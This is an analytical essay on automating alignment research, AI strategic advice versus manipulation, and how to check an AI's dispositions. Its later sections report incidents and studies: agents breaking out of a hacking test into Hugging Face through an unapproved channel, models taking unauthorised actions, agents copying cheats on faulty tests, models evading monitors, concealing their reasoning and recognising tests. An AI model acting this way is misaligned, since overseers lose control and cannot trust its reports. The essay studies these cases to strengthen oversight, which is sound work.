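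The critic also argued that companies have better ways than philosophy to train creativity for AI research. If a model makes a billion attempts at a mathematics problem, a checker can find the one that works and training can reward it. In philosophy, nobody can reliably pick out the one brilliant argument among a billion attempts, so a company that wanted more inventive AI researchers would be unlikely to start there.

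The index partly supports the critic. Claude Fable 5 beat Anthropic's other models on many benchmarks but not on this one, and leading models from Meta and Google showed the same pattern. The abilities are therefore at least partly separate. But scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, as companies released generally stronger models. That makes the abilities harder to separate and suggests that some of the improvement will come without special effort.

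The critic has the better argument about narrow subjects such as ethics and decision theory, and the author conceded that improving these was less likely to help automate AI research. The author's case is stronger for general judgement about which research is worth doing, because a capabilities team would want that just as much. The critic also raised a danger that the post hadn't discussed. Companies aren't already training some skills useful for a takeover, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around an AI, so a safety researcher who improved those skills could add real risk.

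In the example, some spillover would be tolerable. If faster conceptual work raised the speed-up in alignment research from 3 to 4.8, but also raised the speed-up in capabilities research from 5 to 6, alignment researchers would do eight years' work before the dangerous AI arrived, instead of six. The spillover would have to raise the capabilities figure to 8 to cancel that benefit. But even at 6, the dangerous AI would arrive after 20 months instead of 24, so campaigners and regulators would have four months less to act.

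### Whether intelligence is the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers limit useful automated alignment research more than intelligence does. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, when AI is very capable but not yet out of control. The paper argues that they wrongly assume progress on alignment will keep pace with AI's abilities, and that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity.

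The experiment on the ten failures partly fits this view. Before the agents could do anything useful, people had to build and validate the tests, keep some of them hidden, and set up monitors to catch cheating. A company that waited for smarter AI before doing that work would waste part of the critical period. But the agents doing open-ended research had plenty of computing power and a well-chosen question, and experts still rejected their results, so intelligence, or at least good judgement, seems to be a bottleneck too.

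Institutions could become the tighter limit as AI improves. Suppose a company takes three months to decide whether a worrying result should delay its next model, and can consider only one result at a time. Over the example's two years, it could make only eight such decisions, however many worrying results its AI researchers found.

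## Can strategic advice be separated from manipulation?

A company that can make only eight major safety decisions in two years has to make them well. Its directors must judge whether a worrying result justifies a delay, what competitors would do during the delay, and how far to trust a promise that everyone will slow down together. Governments negotiating over AI face the same questions with more parties involved. An AI that had studied every arms treaty and could work through each side's likely replies might give them much better advice than they get now, but it might also be able to talk them into almost anything.

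### Dai's proposal

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, suggests making AIs better at high-level strategy. A competent enough AI might realise that it should not build its own successor yet, because it isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to do so safely. It could then advise and persuade people to arrange a global pause, and help them carry it out.

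Dai prefers this to AIs refusing to do capabilities research. A company would treat a refusal as a fault and train it away, and a less competent AI might see no reason to refuse. He had earlier hoped to improve AIs' philosophical reasoning, but now thinks strategy may be much easier to train, because the goal is clearer and the skill builds on ordinary planning.

The proposal suits someone who is fairly confident that AIs near human level will be aligned but worried about later ones. Dai warns that if the near-human-level AIs are misaligned, being better at strategy would help them take over.

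Some commenters doubted that seeing the danger would lead to a pause. One said many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the world. AIs would eventually have more influence, but the commenter expected that if they succeeded in refusing, it would mostly be because they had taken over. Another suggested that an AI might find a way to improve itself that was reasonably safe for the AI, and so have no reason of its own to recommend stopping.

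Another reply to Dai is that developers should build tools that improve people's own strategic thinking, especially in groups. A tool might list a plan's assumptions or prompt the planner to consider what would change their mind. People would still make the decision and would keep some of the skill after they stopped using the tool.

### What manipulation adds

Suppose an AI advises a minister who is negotiating a treaty to slow AI development. Honest advice and manipulation would draw on much the same skills.

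| Skill | Use in honest advice | Use in manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people | Warning that the other side will reject a clause | Working out which false claim they will believe |
| Framing a case | Explaining a pause in terms of what the finance ministry cares about | Leaving out the cost that would change the ministry's mind |
| Knowing what moves people | Finding a concession that answers a real fear | Inflaming the fear to hurry the decision |

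The AI could manipulate the other side on the minister's orders, which is misuse, or manipulate the minister for its own ends, which could be a step towards takeover.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines *rational persuasion* as influence that is open about its goals and offers facts and reasons for the person to weigh, and manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this distinction is contentious in practice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives examples that are hard to classify. Charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without clearly bypassing reason. People also often believe what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, which is not usually manipulation.

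The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists, among other tactics, making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on your advice. A very good adviser would cause the same doubt honestly, by being right more often than the minister. Whether the minister is being manipulated depends partly on whether her doubt is justified, which she may be unable to judge.

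Akbulut and colleagues tested how much a model's manipulation depends on its instructions, in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India that covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others talked to a version that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

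In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but the difference between the two was not significant. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate did help on at least one measure. The same model manipulated more than three times as often when told to, which suggests that the difference between advice and manipulation depends mostly on how a model is used, not on what it can do. The 8.8% is still a concern, because a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation that nobody had requested.

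### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. They also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

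Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Training a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies raised the effect by as much as 51%. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only less than half a point on average. Someone's age, politics and stated reasons therefore seem to matter much less than the amount of facts and evidence in the argument, although a long-serving adviser would have far more information about its client than these models had about participants.

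Hackenburg and colleagues report that the methods that increased persuasion most tended to reduce accuracy. Their detailed results mostly support this, with exceptions.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, instead of another strategy | Higher | 62% instead of 78% |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
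| Picking the replies predicted to persuade, in open models | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | No significant change | Up 4.9 points |

When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. False claims also don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

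The most persuasive combination of methods produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would hear about three times as many true claims as usual and seven times as many false ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to make people believe conspiracy theories. This gives some hope of separating informing from misleading, but such a rule does little to stop a model from making a one-sided case out of true facts. For example, a model advising on a treaty could accurately describe every benefit and leave out the main risk.

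### More claims than anyone can check

By 2026, AI was more persuasive in text conversations than people who argue professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

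The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

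Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this decline offers little protection when the person being persuaded is a minister who will sign something within the week.

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions or give money after a conversation with an AI. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving information about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of strategies, including emotional appeals and asking people to imagine regretting inaction, raised it by 23.7 points. An adviser that only gave information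 would therefore lose about a third of its power to get people to act, but perhaps little of its power to change their minds.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

The people in all these experiments had agreed to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an everyday assistant could steer people without their noticing. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

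Eight weeks of the chatbot's attempts to influence participants moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about one percentage point, compared with 21 after the single conversation. The chatbot had few opportunities to raise the subject, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to influence never saw it mentioned. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

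These results are reassuring about covert propaganda in ordinary chatbots, but much less so about strategic advisers. A minister asks her AI adviser about policy every day and wants a long answer with a recommendation. The adviser doesn't need to wait for a chance to persuade her, and she won't be suspicious when it argues for something, because that is its job. The open-conversation result is probably the better guide to the adviser's influence.

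### AI that helps groups agree

A mediator also needs to know what people will accept. Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups write a statement of their common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the steps:

1. Each member writes down an opinion.
2. One model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
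3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner or a few of the leading drafts.
5. The members criticise the winning draft, the system writes new versions, and the members vote again.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported the original test of the system, which had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, a little over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

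Most of the Habermas Machine's success came from the simulated election, which relies on predicting what each person will endorse. A manipulator would want the same predictions. Suppose eight of the 32 drafts would be acceptable to everyone. Whoever chooses among those eight can favour their own position, and no group member would have any reason to object. The Habermas Machine has the skill to do this, but a published rule for choosing and a vote by the people concerned keep it from doing so.

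Agreement can also be the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the critic Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Agreement is the purpose of a treaty negotiation, but if a safety board is deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, a statement that everyone can sign might hide the most important disagreement.

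An AI that only asks questions has less opportunity to steer. Li, Qian and colleagues tested such an AI on 1,173 Americans in groups of three (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026). Before discussing a policy, some participants talked for seven minutes with the AI, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video.

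The groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions, with about 62% of them scoring above the typical group that had watched the video. Writing alone made no detectable difference. People who had used the AI changed their minds earlier, but by the end their opinions had moved no further than anyone else's, and in no different direction. This is encouraging for building tools for human thinking, although an AI did the scoring, and the experiment measured the quality of the discussions, not whether the groups reached wiser decisions. Groups whose members already agreed, as may be true of many boards and cabinets, saw no benefit.

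### Open reasoning, rivals and results

Dai's adviser would have to do more than ask questions, so people would need a way to check its recommendations. The simplest way is to make it show its evidence and assumptions, and say what would change its advice. But the experiments suggest that people rarely notice false claims in conversation, so someone other than the listener has to check them. Limiting how much the adviser can say would help, because a minister's staff can check 12 claims before a meeting much more easily than 37. Even if the claims are checked, an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

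A minister could also consult a second AI, preferably from another developer, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But advisers may adjust to this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser whose client might also ask an AI, and finds that the adviser has an incentive to shift its recommendation to offset the advice it expects the AI to give.

Suppose an AI adviser wants a 12-month pause in AI development. It expects the minister to get a recommendation of six months from a second AI and split the difference, so it recommends 18 months. If she never asks the second AI, she may choose a pause that even the adviser considers too long. A minister would do better to have the two AIs criticise each other's evidence than to average their recommendations.

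The most convincing way to check strategic advice would be to see whether it works, but it can rarely be tested in time. Dai himself says that high-level strategy gets "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and depends on human evaluations. Suppose a government wants to know whether its adviser is right 70% of the time or only 60%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 180 clear results, which would take 15 years at one major decision a month.

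Many decisions never produce a clear result. If a government pauses AI development and no disaster follows, nobody can be sure whether the pause prevented one. The government could ask its adviser for predictions it can check sooner, such as whether the other side in a negotiation will accept a clause by Friday. A good record would show that the adviser understands people, but it would give little evidence about the adviser's aims, since a scheming adviser would take care to be honest on routine questions.

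### Who commands the adviser

Firms and governments will have the strongest advisers first. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that whoever has the best access to persuasive AI could gain influence. Even if everyone had equal access, the suppliers could gain influence because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

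A supplier's influence can be crude. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. They suggest that independent auditors could catch subtler steering by regularly asking public chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. Auditing an AI adviser inside a ministry would be much harder, because outsiders can't see the questions or the answers. Users' suspicion offers some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded by a model they think is politically biased. But that suspicion would also make them discount honest advice.

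The conflict of interest is sharpest when an AI company asks its own model whether to stop. Like Greenblatt, a commenter on Dai's post worries that companies will train their AIs not to give unwelcome warnings, but this could happen without anyone intending it. If the people rating the model's answers find warnings tiresome, training could gradually remove those warnings, and the model would sincerely reassure the company's directors instead.

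When governments negotiate, an adviser that serves one side will help that side get more, so the other side has good reason to distrust any deal it proposes. Another commenter thought that sound strategic advice might be decisive if it were given impartially to everyone involved. Two governments might accept a shared adviser if both could inspect its training, ask it the same questions and see all its answers. A third commenter expected strategic skill to improve along with AI in general, but thought that advice all sides could trust would need separate work on validation, auditing and institutions, which "won't happen by default".

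## Can dispositions be checked in an AI strong enough for these jobs?

Two governments that inspected a shared AI adviser's training and asked it the same questions would be trying to learn its disposition, especially whether it would stay honest when it could gain by misleading them. The same problem arises in any job that needs an AI strong enough to do serious harm, because someone has to find out what the AI is disposed to do before it gets the chance to do it.

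### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from putting a model in test situations where it could cheat, lie or exceed its instructions, and counting how often it does. A model that behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests could still misbehave up to about 0.3% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 times in a million tasks.

Models can also recognise tests, and as they get better at it, passing a test becomes weaker evidence that a model is not scheming. Suppose the estimated chance that a model is scheming is 10%, and an honest model would pass a test 99% of the time. If a schemer that mistook the test for real work would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2%. If schemers recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.6%.

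This has already made one result hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with its usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

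A second kind of evidence is *visible reasoning*, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. In spring 2026 the most advanced models still needed it for hard tasks, so reading it was likely to reveal misbehaviour, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they would have to plan in writing.

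That protection had weakened by December. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models also evaded a monitor that saw only their actions, and did so more often than earlier models had. These findings are about capability, since the models were following instructions. But such capabilities make it harder to learn about disposition, and AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than they anticipated.

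Researchers can also look inside the network. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the internal activity that appears in a small open model when someone tells it that it may cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the activity reached 0.49 after the model saw that a teammate's cheat had gone through, so the teammate's success had part of the same internal effect as permission. The method worked because Vaid could produce clear examples of permission for comparison. Nobody has confirmed examples of a strong AI secretly planning a takeover, so a search for that would have to rely on artificial ones.

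The last kind of evidence is a model's record in use, which covers far more situations than any test. METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low, but said it would have been less confident without the model's record of public use. But a record includes only the misbehaviour that somebody finds. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's search had missed a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

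### Low risk because the models are weak

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

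Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reviewed that second rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

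The reason for a risk rating matters more than the rating itself. If *b* is the probability that a model has aims that would lead it to attempt something catastrophic, and *s* is the probability that it would succeed if it tried, the risk is *bs*. When *b* is 10% and *s* is 0.1%, the risk is one in 10,000, and a reviewer can call it low while knowing very little about *b*. If a later model has the same dispositions but *s* is 50%, the risk is 5%.

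Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes or might change suddenly with scale. In its spring assessment of the leading companies' agents, METR found them much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering. A good strategic adviser needs strategic judgement and the ability to model adversaries, so a developer that built one would remove much of the present reason for thinking the risk is low.

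The same is happening with the other jobs. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, in the best-documented case of strong agents misbehaving at scale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

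Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets that the company hosts. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. According to the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

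The agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on that goal in its first statement, and later found that the break-in hadn't improved their scores. This fits METR's report from the spring. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or to appear to have finished it, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The Decoder counts 44 incidents of deliberate misbehaviour in that report.

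An agent's narrow aim is somewhat reassuring about takeover, but less so about relying on such agents for research. Almost all the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 (of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Alignment research also has many problems that may have no solution, and an agent that will do nearly anything to appear to have solved one is a poor researcher.

The agents also didn't all behave alike. Some wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and refused to join. One stopped because the action seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent approved it. A tester who had tested only one of these agents could have misjudged the rest.

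Better evidence was available at the time. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of visible reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had also noticed early signs in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July didn't grasp how much those signs mattered. So at least some of these dispositions were detectable, but the company didn't recognize them in time. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

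### Cheating that spreads between agents

OpenAI found that agents had adopted goals from one another. In November, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested something similar in 17 controlled, preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

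| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| On a new problem, after seeing no cheat on the last one | 32% |
| In a network of 256, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
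| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The rows come from several experiments with somewhat different instructions, so the fairest comparisons are within each pair. The agents in a pair had the same weights and the same rule, but they behaved very differently depending on what they saw their teammates do. Tests of one agent at a time would have missed this, and the plans for automated research involve thousands of agents building on one another's work. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69%, and one accepted cheat may be enough to lead the others to cheat.

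Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet marked as accepted, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

Some models did better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. However, four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Opus 5.5's behavior might not carry over to a different setting.

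### The hopeful reading

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in 2025 that AIs' skills useful for research, such as programming and mathematics, were improving faster than their conduct was worsening or their ability to sabotage covertly was growing. He saw no law that misalignment increases predictably with capability. On that trend, AI could double the speed of research before becoming seriously dangerous, unless both misalignment and the ability to sabotage suddenly jumped.

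A good deal of later evidence supports him. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help, which suggests that something like the doubling has arrived at one company without a catastrophe. Models have found thousands of software flaws for defenders and done days of research work at a time. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's test, for whatever reason, which one wouldn't expect if conduct simply got worse with capability. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned, though he remains very worried about later ones.

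Developers can also greatly reduce harmful conduct. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. If 1% of 50,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction would leave five instead of 500. But the improvement came from the instructions and software, so anyone who stole the weights and ran the model without them would lose it. Even five misbehaving agents may be too many if other agents copy them.

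One critic told Kwa that the harmlessness of current AIs is little evidence of how an AI able to double the speed of the most important safety research would behave. Weak systems have few chances to do anything catastrophic, so their good record may reflect only a lack of opportunity. In the earlier example of an AI that would rebel only if its chance of success passed 90%, no amount of evidence from below that point would have distinguished it from an honest AI.

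The critic's reply is right about scheming but is weaker for other kinds of misalignment. An agent that cheats because training rewarded cheating has no reason to wait until it is strong, so people can watch whether the habit grows or shrinks from one model to the next. Kwa's trend is reasonable evidence about that sort of misbehaviour, and it is more useful if capability increases gradually.

Kwa also said he would change his mind if research judgement stagnated while misbehaviour grew more frequent or more egregious. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company is more egregious than the cheating people knew about in 2025. Research judgement is still weak, though it isn't clear that it has stopped improving. He also warned that good tests of alignment didn't exist and that models might soon start reasoning in a form people can't read. AISI's December findings seem to support the second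 warning.

### What a convincing check would have to show

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. A convincing check would therefore need evidence the developer hadn't trained the model to produce. This applies to visible reasoning too. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed cheating, and the model learned to hide its intention while continuing to cheat.

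The check would also need a known error rate. Researchers can estimate it by training some models to have hidden bad aims, mixing them with ordinary ones, and testing whether auditors who don't know which is which can find them. Auditors who caught 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such models (the 95% upper confidence limit), and aims that arise by accident may be harder to find than ones that researchers put there.

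The test conditions would have to resemble the job. For alignment research, that means many copies of the model working together for months, seeing one another's successes and failures, and facing some problems that can't be solved. The model would have to behave equally well whether or not it believed anyone was testing it.

Developers will keep building stronger models, so a check on today's model is of limited use unless it also helps predict how the next one will behave. A developer could publish a forecast of how often its next model will misbehave in specified situations, then let outsiders measure the actual rate. Several successive accurate forecasts, across real increases in capability, would be much better evidence than several good scores. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. Anthropic's redactions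 to METR's assessment of its research speed suggest that companies will resist some of this disclosure.

Finally, the conclusion would have to hold without assuming that the model is weak. In the calculation above, if *s* is 50%, keeping the risk at one in 10,000 requires showing that *b* is at most one in 5,000. METR's reviewers found no evidence close to that strong for the models Anthropic had in July.
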